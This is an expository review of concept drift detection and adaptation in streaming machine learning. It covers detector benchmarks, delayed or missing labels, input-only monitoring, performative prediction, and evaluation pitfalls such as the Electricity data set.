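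Albert Bifet proposed three measures in 2017 that many later studies use: the mean time between false alarms, the mean time to detection, and the share of drifts that the detector misses. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the detection probability. A researcher needs all three, because a detector that raises an alarm at every example misses nothing and has no delay, despite its constant false alarms. The measures require knowing when the drifts happened, which is rarely possible with real data. Researchers have therefore relied on artificial streams, in which they place the drifts themselves.

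The alternative is to retrain a model whenever the detector raises an alarm and score the model's predictions. Khan and Sadaoui did this for fifteen methods, even though they knew where the drifts were in their six artificial streams. When they paired each of six window-based detectors with the same simple classifier, all six had the same average score on abrupt drifts. We learn little about the detectors from such a tie, because the score also depends on how well the classifier recovers after retraining, and with some classifiers early and late alarms can lead to similar scores.

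### What the comparisons found

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on an initial stretch of data, then ran drift detectors over successive test batches without retraining. They used three artificial data sets, each with ten random seeds. ADWIN found every abrupt drift in the right batch and gave no false alarms. DDM and EDDM missed the drift in all ten runs on all three data sets, with each of the five classifiers.

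ADWIN's perfect score rests on little evidence, though, because each artificial stream had only two pre-drift batches in which a false alarm could occur. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still gave no false alarms but detected the drift much later. When gradual drifts lasted 10,000 examples or more, the error-based detectors had false alarm rates of up to 100%. Such a high rate is odd before a drift, and it may mean that the slow transitions had already begun in those batches.

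Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also used two real data sets whose drifts earlier research had dated. One comes from the electricity market of New South Wales, where new trading rules took effect on 2 May 1997, and ADWIN flagged the right week. The other covers airline delays, which follow a different pattern from Friday to Sunday. ADWIN with a naive Bayes classifier did best on this set, catching the change on Friday but also giving a false alarm on one of the two weekdays before it. Most other combinations of detector and classifier gave false alarms on both weekdays. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubted that error-based detectors could be used in practice.

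*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* contains a much larger test. Its experiments cover 14 detectors on seven real data sets of roughly 8,500 to 100,000 examples. The researchers shuffled each data set to remove any drift it already had, and then inserted one drift at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. They used four kinds of drift, each in an abrupt and a gradual form:

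- Class prior: drop some examples of one class.
- Label swap: give all examples of one class another class's label, which is real drift.
- Feature permutation: rearrange the input columns.
- Feature filtering: drop examples in which one feature is above its median.

The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination. A decision tree made the predictions, learning from every example and receiving each label immediately. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the drift and a deadline 500 to 2,500 examples after the drift ended, depending on the data set. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Recall is, roughly, the share of drifts that the detector caught. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. The researchers chose each detector's settings on six data sets and tested it on the seventh.

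The table gives the results for label swaps, averaged over the data sets. GMA is a control chart based on a moving average that gives recent errors more weight. STEPD compares a model's accuracy on recent examples with its earlier accuracy, and SEED, like ADWIN, compares parts of a window.

| Detector | F1, abrupt | Recall, abrupt | Precision, gradual | Recall, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
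| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Even SEED, the best of the 14 detectors, caught fewer than three in five abrupt label swaps, and more than three quarters of its alarms on gradual swaps were false. GMA caught every swap because it raised alarms almost constantly. DDM's high recall on gradual drifts probably has a similar cause. Its precision was only 6%, and the period in which an alarm counted as correct was twice as long for gradual drifts as for abrupt ones, so a detector with frequent false alarms was more likely to be right by chance.

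The 2026 benchmark is a hard test. On its longest streams, at least 50,000 examples came before the drift, and each trial had only one drift to find, so a few false alarms were enough to ruin a detector's precision. The tree also kept learning, so the extra errors after a drift could fade before a slow detector had counted enough of them. These conditions may explain why ADWIN's F1 score on abrupt drifts from the artificial generator SEA was only 0.04 in this benchmark, when it had a perfect record on abrupt SEA drifts in the 2022 study. In that study the classifier was frozen, so its errors stayed high after the drift, and there were few opportunities for a false alarm.

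The benchmark's results cast doubt on its claim that the relative ranking of detectors is largely the same with other classifiers. On label swaps in the electricity data, Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 when it monitored the usual tree and 0.78 when it monitored a boosted ensemble, where only SEED did better. ADWIN rose from 0.19 to 0.68. SEED and STEPD did well with all five classifiers, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence against Page-Hinkley, which the paper describes as ineffective regardless of its settings. Shuffling the data also removed the dependence between neighboring examples, so detectors may give more false alarms on streams where mistakes cluster than they did in the benchmark.

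### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors in the benchmark did better with settings tuned on other data sets than with their defaults. SEED was the exception. The researchers attribute much of STEPD's success to tuning. But a tuned threshold stays fixed once the stream begins. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that it should change over time, and that the aim should be accurate predictions instead of a good balance between false alarms and delay.

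One of their three theorems states that perfect detection, with no false alarms and no delay, may not give the best predictions. For example, responding to a very slight drift can make a model forget useful knowledge. The news reader who only lost interest in houses didn't need a new model either. Another theorem states that no single threshold is best for every data set, model and method of adaptation.

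The theorem about changing thresholds is weaker than their description of it. The theorem is that the best sequence of thresholds does at least as well as the best fixed threshold, which must be true because a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. It also compares the best choices in hindsight, whereas a working system has to choose its thresholds before the data arrive.

Their algorithm sets the detector's threshold by experiment. When the detector raises an alarm, three versions of the model run side by side for several batches of data. One has adapted to the previous batch, as if the alarm had come too late. Another has adapted to the current batch, and the third has not adapted at all, as if the alarm were false. If the version adapted to the previous batch predicts best, the algorithm lowers the threshold to the detector's statistic from one batch earlier. If the unadapted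 version predicts best, it raises the threshold slightly above the statistic's current value. Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

On airline data, the detector HDDM-W raised 36 alarms, and the model's accuracy was 48.64%. With the changing threshold, it raised three alarms, and accuracy rose to 58.31%. Most gains on artificial data were below two percentage points, and the method sometimes did worse. With another detector on the airline data, accuracy fell from 55.62% to 52.17% when the model trained only after alarms. The results measure accuracy, so they do not show how many of the 36 alarms were false. The algorithm also learns only from alarms, so if the threshold starts so high that the detector never fires, the algorithm makes no comparison and never lowers the threshold.

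### A sequence of errors

Tuning does not change the data each detector needs. DDM uses a record of whether each prediction was right, ADWIN uses numbers within a known range, and CUSUM uses a measure of how far each prediction missed. All three can count an error only after the true label arrives. Detectors that monitor only the model's inputs don't need labels. The one in the 2026 benchmark found nearly all abrupt feature permutations but scored zero on label swaps.

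According to Bayram and colleagues, the main advantage of error-based detectors is that they respond only when a model's performance suffers. But the detector receives a 0, meaning no error, for any answer that matches the recorded label, even a bad one. Two models that make their recorded mistakes at the same moments will set off the same alarms, even if they arrive at their predictions in very different ways.

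## When true labels are late, missing or influenced by the model

The calculations so far assumed that every true label arrives immediately. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive supervised learning relies on this assumption, but write that in practice feedback can be late, unreliable, biased or costly. A food retailer knows its sales by the time of the next forecast, but a bank that predicts bankruptcies a year ahead must wait a year to check its predictions. Gama and colleagues also remark that easily available feedback "implies no need for automated predictions". This doesn't apply to the retailer, who needs the forecast before the sales happen. It does apply to a spam filter, because a user who marked every message would have no use for one. In practice, users correct some of the filter's mistakes, and the system can occasionally prompt them to label a message.

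For an industrial boiler, true labels are never available. Operators want to know the mass flow, the rate at which fuel enters the boiler, but they only have readings from scales under the fuel container. Engineers can only estimate the true flow afterward by inspecting old readings, so any error they calculate is the difference between two estimates. Other systems learn from a substitute for the label. For example, a system that classifies tweets about a political party can learn from the emoticons in them, so people don't have to label tweets by hand. A sarcastic smiley then counts as approval, and the mistake does not show up in the error rate. Human ratings are a similar substitute used to train language models.

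Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race organized by the US defense research agency DARPA, had a better source of feedback. Its lasers labeled the terrain at short and medium range, so no person had to. The software used those labels to learn what drivable ground looked like in camera images, so that the car could slow down if the surface further ahead seemed undrivable. It had to keep relearning this, because the color of drivable ground varied with the light, the surface and the dust on the camera. The software modeled these colors as a set of bell curves, which it adjusted when the light changed slowly and replaced when the car moved, say, from a paved to an unpaved road. Few systems have a second sensor that can check the first one during operation.

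### Waiting and paying for labels

*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label, which is infinite if the label never comes. Most of the work it reviews on learning from partly labeled streams assumes that the labels that do come are prompt, and it describes the combination of late and missing labels as largely unexplored.

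A constant label latency adds to the detection delay. In the earlier example, DDM raised its alarm 104 examples after the error rate jumped to 30%. If every label arrives 10,000 examples late, the alarm comes after 10,104 examples, when the model has made about 3,030 mistakes instead of 31. The newest labels available for retraining are also 10,000 examples old, so they may describe an outdated concept. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* cites tests by Parreira and Prati on eleven data sets, in which measured performance fell as latency grew.

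A company can instead pay people to label the examples that would improve the model most, usually the inputs on which it is least certain. This is called active learning. Gomes and colleagues warn that the labels may arrive too slowly and that drift can make the chosen examples obsolete. Choosing examples this way can also hide drift. If the news model predicts with high confidence that the reader doesn't want holiday articles, the company never has those articles labelled, and it misses the change when the reader starts planning a holiday. Žliobaitė and co-authors therefore required that a strategy for drifting streams be able to find changes anywhere among the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient* (2025) objects that labels bought to check a model are wasted when the model turns out to be stable. Even if those labels are useless for further training, they are evidence that the model still works.

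Missing labels do more damage when the model's own decisions determine which labels are missing. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. According to the same algebraic framework, if the delay and the choice of labels are independent of both the model and the true answer, the measured error is merely out of date; otherwise it is biased. In a tutorial on change detection, Boracchi (2024) describes fraud investigators who check only the payments a classifier flags, so their feedback does not represent the whole stream of payments.

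Suppose a classifier flags 100 of a bank's 10,000 daily payments, and 80 of the 100 are fraudulent. A new scam then adds 50 frauds a day, and the classifier misses all of them. Investigators still confirm 80 of 100 alerts, so the measured error stays the same. One remedy is to audit a random 1% of the unflagged payments. Investigators would then check about 99 more payments a day and find one of the new frauds every two days on average, though customers' complaints may reach the bank sooner.

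### Comparing old and new inputs

Another approach is to look for changes in the inputs, which requires no labels after deployment. The detectors that Lukats and colleagues tested all compare a reference window, meant to represent a stable concept, with a window of the latest examples, and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. The user has to choose the window size, but Lukats and colleagues found no discussion in the publications they reviewed of how to choose one that covers a stable concept.

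*Unsupervised concept drift detection with a discriminative classifier* presents D3, a method that marks the examples in one window "old" and those in the other "new", then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If both windows come from the same distribution, the classifier will be right only about half the time on examples it has not trained on. D3 reports drift if the classifier's accuracy passes a threshold that the user has set.

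We can apply this to the earlier property news example, assuming windows of equal size and the best possible classifier. When the new editor starts writing "residence", the word appears in 20% of new articles and in no old ones. A classifier that labels an article "new" only if it contains the word is right about all of the old articles and 20% of the new ones, or 60% overall. In the housing crisis, articles on houses rise from 50% to 80% of the stream. The best rule is to label house articles new and holiday articles old, which is right for 80% of the new articles and 50% of the old ones, or 65% overall. When the reader buys a house, the articles don't change.

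| Event | Accuracy in telling old articles from new | Error of the model that predicts relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| New editor | 60% | 26% |
| Housing crisis | 65% | 10% |
| House purchase | 50% | 90% |

D3 gives its strongest signal for the crisis, which does the model no harm, and no signal for the purchase, which ruins it. A better classifier or a larger sample would not help D3 detect the purchase, because the distribution of any quantity computed from the inputs alone depends only on p(X), which the purchase leaves unchanged. This includes the model's predictions and its confidence in them.

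An input-only detector can therefore find a change in p(y|X) only if p(X) changes with it. *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (Krempl and Spiliopoulou) takes this condition from *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010), which examines when a change can be detected before the labels arrive. If the reader's change of plans led the site to send more holiday articles, D3 could detect that shift in the inputs. But an operator without recent labels cannot check whether the condition holds.

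Assumptions about the cause of a change can sometimes make up for missing labels. In the clinic example, 90% of flu patients cough and 10% of the others do. If a share f of patients has flu, the share who cough is 10% + 0.8f, which is 14% when 5% of patients have flu and 50% when half of them do. A clinic that knows these figures can estimate the spread of flu from the share of patients who cough, without testing anyone. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops this idea into a running test, based on CUSUM, for changes in prevalence such as a disease outbreak. The method relies on p(X|y) staying fixed. If an allergy season made 48% of the patients without flu cough, about half of all patients would cough, and the clinic would infer an epidemic when only 5% had flu.

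### Tests of monitoring without labels

Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications related to unsupervised drift detection. Only ten described a fully unsupervised detector that met their criteria, which included enough detail to implement it. Three of the ten were too slow or depended on chance. The team tested the other seven on eleven real data streams and recommended D3, IBDD or SPLL, depending on which measure matters to the user. IBDD calculates the mean squared difference between the windows. SPLL fits a mixture of bell curves to the reference data and calculates how unlikely the recent data are under that mixture.

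The evidence for these recommendations is limited, because the times of the drifts were known for only one stream. On the others, Lukats and colleagues had to judge each detector by the accuracy of a classifier paired with it. On several real streams, that measure favors detectors that raise frequent alarms, whether or not the alarms are right. They also tried lift-per-drift, which accounts for the number of alarms, but found problems with it too. The benchmark helps users choose between unsupervised detectors, but it gives little information about how many harmful drifts they would miss.

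Simulations can show whether monitors detect drift before labels arrive, since the researcher decides what changes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates drift for a model that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. As the drift grew, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, so a larger share of the people it picked out did not seek treatment. Monitors on the 22 input features gave no reliable signal. One raised occasional alerts, but it also did so before the drift began, and another never raised any. A detector that used labels responded to the fall in precision, but only once the labels arrived. With realistic delays of months to years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

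Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions. He inserted drifts of known kinds and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days, which he calls the blind period. His combination of indicators detected every drift in the inputs, and every mixed drift, in all the monitoring windows. It never detected a change in p(y|X) with constant p(X). That failure follows from the argument above and would hold for any data set. The perfect detection of the other drifts is less informative, because he inserted them himself and real changes may be smaller or slower.

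Solozobov also proposes a score for whether a firm has enough evidence to keep relying on a model. In a simulation where the experimenter knew which kind of drift, if any, was present, the score had fallen by day 60 to 0.418 without drift and to 0.242 under the undetectable drift. A firm in the blind period would not know which case applied, since its indicators look the same in both. Firms can also estimate accuracy from the model's stated confidence, but Solozobov points out that this is circular, because the estimate is valid only while the confidence is well calibrated, and drift tends to destroy that calibration. If the news model gave each answer 90% confidence before the house purchase, it still does so afterward, when only 10% of its answers are right.

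### When predictions change the outcomes

Near the end of their survey, Gama and colleagues warn about systems whose behavior shapes their own feedback. Researchers usually compare adaptive methods by replaying recorded data, which doesn't work when the system's actions would have changed the recording. For example, a news site's log holds the reader's reactions to articles that the old filter displayed, but not to the other articles a new filter would have displayed. Gama and colleagues therefore expected more studies to test methods in real operation.

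*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers along the fastest route that the route becomes congested. They also describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, and an error-based detector would count that as a failure of the model.

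Suppose a bakery predicts its daily sales and bakes to match, and a fuller shelf attracts more buyers. In this invented example, it sells an average of 10 loaves plus half the number it predicted. Each time the bakery retrains, the new model predicts the average sales made while the previous model was in use.

| Model | Prediction | Average sales while in use | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 15 | 5 |
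| Second | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |

The predictions approach 20, where they stop changing because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Until then, a sensitive detector reports drift after each update. It is right by the usual definition, since the distribution of sales has changed, but the update caused that change. Retraining in response to one alarm sets off the next, until the changes, which halve each time, are too small to distinguish from day-to-day variation. If sales were 10 loaves plus 1.2 times the prediction, successive models would predict 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 loaves, and the predictions would keep growing until the number of customers limited sales.

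Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles in general. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. At each step, the new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Their main theorem uses three quantities:

- ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance.
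- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss function curves upward around its minimum.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error (y − θ)², β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the bakery ε is 0.5, which is why the distance to 20 halves every round. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never converge if the loss lacks this curvature or smoothness, or if ε is as large as γ/β. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever.

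This kind of overshooting can sometimes be fixed. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. Suppose drivers avoid a road with a long predicted delay, so that the average delay is 44 minutes minus 1.2 times the prediction. Starting from 15 minutes, ordinary retraining predicts 26, 12.8, 28.6 and 9.6, moving further from the stable value of 20 each time. If each model trains on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, the predictions after 26 are 19.4, 16.8, 22.3 and 20.6, and they converge on 20. Averaging wouldn't help the bakery with the factor of 1.2, because every round pushes its prediction in the same direction.

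A model can be stable under retraining without being good. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of applicants defaults 10% of the time at the normal rate and 30% of the time at the high one, and the bank charges the high rate when it predicts a risk of 20% or more. A model that predicts 30% is then accurate, and so is one that predicts 10%. Retraining leaves either model unchanged, and an error-based detector raises no alarm. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable model fails here because the default rate jumps when the prediction crosses 20%. A bank that starts with the model that predicts 30% collects no data on how these applicants behave at the normal rate.

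Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss on the data that the model itself brings about. In a version of one of their examples, with numbers added, the chance of an event is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on the stable prediction, 72.2%, which matches the chance that results. The optimal prediction, 75%, produces a chance of only 72.5%, so it is an overstatement. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.2000 against 0.2006, because it makes the event more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

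The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever it is in use, which rules out ordinary drift from outside. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic setting the environment has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. This assumption fits spammers poorly, because those who have learned to evade one filter remember what they learned when the next one arrives. Perdomo and colleagues say that research on concept drift recommends retraining but does not analyze its long-term behavior.

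The bakery's average sales rise from 15 to 17.5 loaves, and from this rise alone a drift detector can't distinguish an effect of the model from growth in the neighborhood. The bakery could find out by keeping the same prediction for a while. Sales will stay at 17.5 if the model caused the rise and keep climbing if the neighborhood is growing. A system that retrains at every alarm changes the prediction before anyone can make that comparison.

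## Updating the model, and whether drift detectors help

An adaptive system must choose which past examples and how much of the old model to keep. Gama and colleagues call the stored examples short-term memory and the models built from them long-term memory. Update methods differ in what they discard and when.

### Forgetting old examples

Some learners store no past examples. Winnow, a linear classifier from 1987, holds one weight per feature and multiplies the weights up or down when a new label shows that its prediction was wrong. It has no explicit forgetting mechanism, so an old concept's influence shrinks only as new examples change the weights.

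A sliding window drops old examples outright. A window of variable size usually depends on a detector, shrinking after an alarm and growing while nothing seems to change. In 2000, Klinkenberg and Joachims proposed a version that doesn't use an alarm. Their system trains several classifiers on recent windows of different lengths, estimates each one's error rate on unseen examples, and uses the window with the lowest estimate.

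Gradual forgetting keeps every example but gives old ones less influence. One formula gives an example that arrived j steps ago the weight

w = exp(−λj)

With λ = 0.01, an example loses half its weight after 69 steps. Suppose the news model predicts a reader's interests from the weighted majority of all past articles. If the reader switches from houses to holiday homes, the prediction changes after 70 articles, even though the model keeps all the old ones. A larger λ makes the prediction change sooner but makes the model less stable, as a shorter window does.

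Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number k of examples without favoring recent ones. Once the reservoir is full, the i-th example enters with probability k/i and replaces a random older one, so every example so far is equally likely to be in the reservoir. If the reservoir holds 200 of 10,000 examples, only about 20 of the 200 come from the latest 1,000.

Windows and fading weights both rely on the assumption that recent data are the most relevant, which can fail when the data are noisy or concepts recur. Gama and colleagues add that windowing can fail when a slow change lasts longer than the window. Suppose a sensor wears out steadily over 10,000 readings, and a detector compares the two halves of a 500-reading window. The averages of the halves differ by only 2.5% of the total change, which is easy to mistake for noise.

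### Updating blindly or on an alarm

Blind adaptation updates the model without checking whether anything has changed. A system may retrain on the latest examples at fixed intervals, weight examples by age, or train on every example as it arrives. Billsus and Pazzani's news filter works this way. Blind methods forget at a constant speed, which is too slow just after a change and wasteful when the concept is stable.

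Informed adaptation updates the model only after a trigger, usually an alarm from a detector such as DDM or ADWIN. It can discard a lot of data at once after a change and none between changes. But if the detector misses a change, the old model stays in use, and a false alarm discards a good model.

After an alarm, the system can replace the whole model or only the affected part. Models such as linear regression and naive Bayes have to be retrained from scratch. A decision tree can be repaired locally, because each branch covers only some of the inputs. This is useful when drift changes the right answer for only a small share of messages, for example when spammers start using a phrase such as "Facebook support" that used to occur in legitimate mail. The CVFDT algorithm checks every split in its tree against a window of recent examples. If a split no longer looks best, CVFDT grows an alternative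 branch alongside the old one and swaps it in once it is more accurate on new data.

Ensembles keep several models and combine their votes. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, published by Kolter and Maloof in 2003, each model has a weight, and each mistake multiplies that weight by a constant β below 1. With β = 0.5, five mistakes in a row cut a model's weight to about 3% of what it was. When the combined vote is wrong, the algorithm adds a new model with weight 1. It also deletes models whose weight falls below a limit. Minku and co-authors found that ensembles of similar models made fewer errors before a drift, but diverse ensembles did better shortly afterward. One method therefore trains an ensemble of each kind and switches to the diverse one when it detects a drift.

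Stored models are most useful when concepts return. A system can deactivate an outdated model instead of deleting it, then reactivate it when its concept returns. Gama and Kosina's framework trains a second layer of models to recognize where each stored model applies. It can then choose a stored model for incoming data before any labels arrive, but only if the current concept can be identified from the inputs.

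### Stability and plasticity

A model that changes easily also loses old knowledge easily. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a learner must be stable enough to withstand noise but plastic enough to learn new patterns. Some neural networks completely forget earlier patterns when they train on new examples, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same connection weights store both old and new patterns, whereas a decision tree can often change one branch without affecting the others. Developers of large neural networks face the same tradeoff whenever they continue training on new data alone.

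In a neural network, this balance depends largely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, points out that the usual practice of shrinking the learning rate toward zero is wrong for a stream, because the model reacts more and more slowly and finally gets stuck in one concept. If the rate stays well above zero, the model can follow a changing concept without a drift detector.

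Read also explains why resetting a model can be a poor way to adapt. A reset removes errors caused by the outdated concept, but the new model has few examples to learn from, so its predictions are erratic. An ensemble averages out some of this variation. During a long drift, frequent alarms lead to frequent resets, which call for larger ensembles. A model that adjusts gradually can keep whatever the old and new concepts have in common.

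Read's experiments compared a model trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, with an ensemble of 100 trees that were reset when detectors signalled drift. Accuracy was similar, at 85.9% against 86.2% on the Electricity data and 95.1% against 93.6% on an artificial stream that drifted throughout. The ensemble sometimes took ten or more times as long. However, Read timed only the first 10,000 examples and used a Python framework. He acknowledges that faster implementations of the trees exist.

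### Testing on each example before training on it

Accuracy figures for streams usually come from prequential evaluation, in which the model predicts each example's label and only then trains on that example. Every example serves as test data and later as training data, so the researcher doesn't have to set any aside. The prequential error is the accumulated loss

S = Σ f(ŷ_t, y_t), summed over all examples so far

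divided by their number. This average hides recent changes, just as DDM's overall error rate did, so researchers often compute it over a sliding window or with fading weights. It also comes from a single run in a single order. Žliobaitė proposed repeating the test on reshuffled copies of the stream that keep neighboring examples close together, to see whether a result depends on one particular order.

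Prequential evaluation can mislead when successive labels resemble each other, because the model learns each label just before it has to predict the next. The best-known case is the Electricity data set, which covers the New South Wales electricity market at half-hour intervals from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found more than 40 drift experiments that used these data and showed that each label is strongly correlated with the ones before it. In one experiment she ignored the inputs, so the change alarms had nothing to do with detecting concept drift. She concluded that high accuracy on this data set doesn't necessarily mean that a method adapts well.

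*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) found that repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time on these data. At that rate, the same label lasts for about 6.5 half-hour periods on average. A naive Bayes model that has just restarted has only the last few labels to learn from, so it favors whichever was most common. That is a good guess during a long run of the same label, whether or not a concept has changed.

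| Method on the Electricity data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% |
| Naive Bayes, reset when ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3% |
| Naive Bayes, reset when DDM raises an alarm | 82.4% |
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% |
| Naive Bayes, reset after every 60 examples | 86.3% |

An improvement after adding a detector does not show that the detector found any drift. In the first three rows, detectors add six points, but the models with these detectors still do worse than repeating the last label. A reset every 30 hours, regardless of the data, does better than both. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) had described this kind of periodic reset, and Gower-Winter and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple retraining without a detector can improve accuracy.

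The problem affects earlier claims. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, reported that their detector significantly improved two classifiers on the Electricity data. They acknowledged that their simple model ignored possible autocorrelation, and said they could not tell whether the detector was responding to abrupt changes or to accumulated gradual drift. *AIBL* (2026) still uses the data set, but reports only online predictions and no recovery times, because nobody has marked where the drifts are.

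### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection has a problem before any classifier is involved. A detector splits a finite window of examples into an older part and a newer part and compares them, because it has no access to the distributions themselves at two moments. Whether it finds drift, and how large the drift looks, depends on the window and where it is split.

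In their example, a single measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its average rises in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. If a detector cuts the window in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, and each half is more spread out than the distribution at any single moment. Moving the cut toward the end makes the newer part represent the present better and the older part represent the start worse. For a steady rise, the difference in averages stays at about half the true change wherever the cut falls.

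An abrupt drift causes the same difficulty if the window is cut in the wrong place. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, and the window holds 900 examples from before the jump and 100 from after it. If the detector compares the two halves of the window, the newer half contains 400 old examples and the model's error rate on it is 14%, so a jump of 20 points looks like a rise of 4. Methods such as ADWIN try many cuts, which helps, but they still have to choose among the examples they kept.

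The researchers conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, mainly because real streams rarely come with a record of their drifts, so nobody can check the detectors' alarms. This is a fair criticism of claims about when a drift happened or how large it was, but it is weaker against the claim that something changed. If the examples are independent and a valid test finds that two stretches of data differ by more than chance would explain, then something probably changed within the window, even if the window was split in the wrong place. However, the examples are often not independent, and then a run of similar examples can look like a new concept.

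### A test on eleven streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested whether detectors are useful anyway by running 22 methods on eleven real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples each. They used prequential evaluation and default settings.

Ten of the methods paired a single model with a detector. The model was either naive Bayes or a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that adds a split only when it has enough examples to be confident of the choice. The detectors were DDM and ADWIN, which monitor errors, and IBDD and two versions of D3, which monitor inputs. After an alarm, the model restarted from scratch. Other versions of the same two models had no detector, or restarted at fixed intervals, usually every 60 examples.

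The rest were mostly random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees trained on varied samples of the data. The adaptive random forest replaces individual trees when its internal detectors find drift. The aggregated Mondrian forest learns from every example but has no detectors. The researchers also used ordinary random forests, which are designed for fixed data sets. They trained one on only the first 100 examples. On most streams they retrained two others after every 50 examples, one on just those 50 and one on all the data so far. The two simplest methods predicted the last label and the most common label, respectively.

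Gower-Winter and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy on each stream and took each method's median rank, where 1 is best. The adaptive random forest had a median rank of 2. The Mondrian forest and the ordinary forest retrained on all data had 3, and the forest retrained on recent data had 4. The ten single models with a detector had median ranks from 9 to 16. The researchers conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it responds to drift, and they ask what a detector is for if keeping the data and retraining works best.

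Predicting the last label gave the best result on Forest Covertype, with 91.4%, ahead of the Mondrian forest at 90.5% and the adaptive forest at 89.4%. It did well there because of how someone had arranged the rows. It also beat both regularly retrained forests on the Electricity data, because they could not use the latest label until their next retraining. On the Rialto stream, the same rule was never right. Its median rank was 22, the worst of any method.

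The median ranks compare forests without detectors with single models that have them, so the two differences are mixed together. Comparing versions of the same learner gives a different picture:

| Learner | Not reset or retrained | Reset or retrained on a schedule | With a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 17 | 12 | 9, 10, 14, 15, 16 |
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 9, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Ordinary random forest | 14 | 3 (all data), 4 (recent data) | Not tested |

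Every detector improved the median rank of both single models. For the Hoeffding tree, all five also did better than resetting on a schedule. For naive Bayes, only two did, both input-based, while DDM and ADWIN did worse than the schedule. The results give some support for using detectors with weak learners, but we can't tell whether they would help a strong one. Testing that would require comparing an ordinary forest that retrains when a detector raises an alarm with the same forest retrained equally often on a schedule.

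The adaptive forest had an advantage over the ordinary forests in this test because it learned from each example immediately. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore ran it again on the same schedule as the retrained forests. Its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on the Electricity data and from 89.4% to 69.7% on Forest Covertype, where the researchers retrained only every 5,000 examples. The Mondrian forest also did worse on most streams. In this second comparison, one of the two ordinary forests had the highest accuracy on all eleven streams. This matters when labels arrive late, because immediate updates are then impossible.

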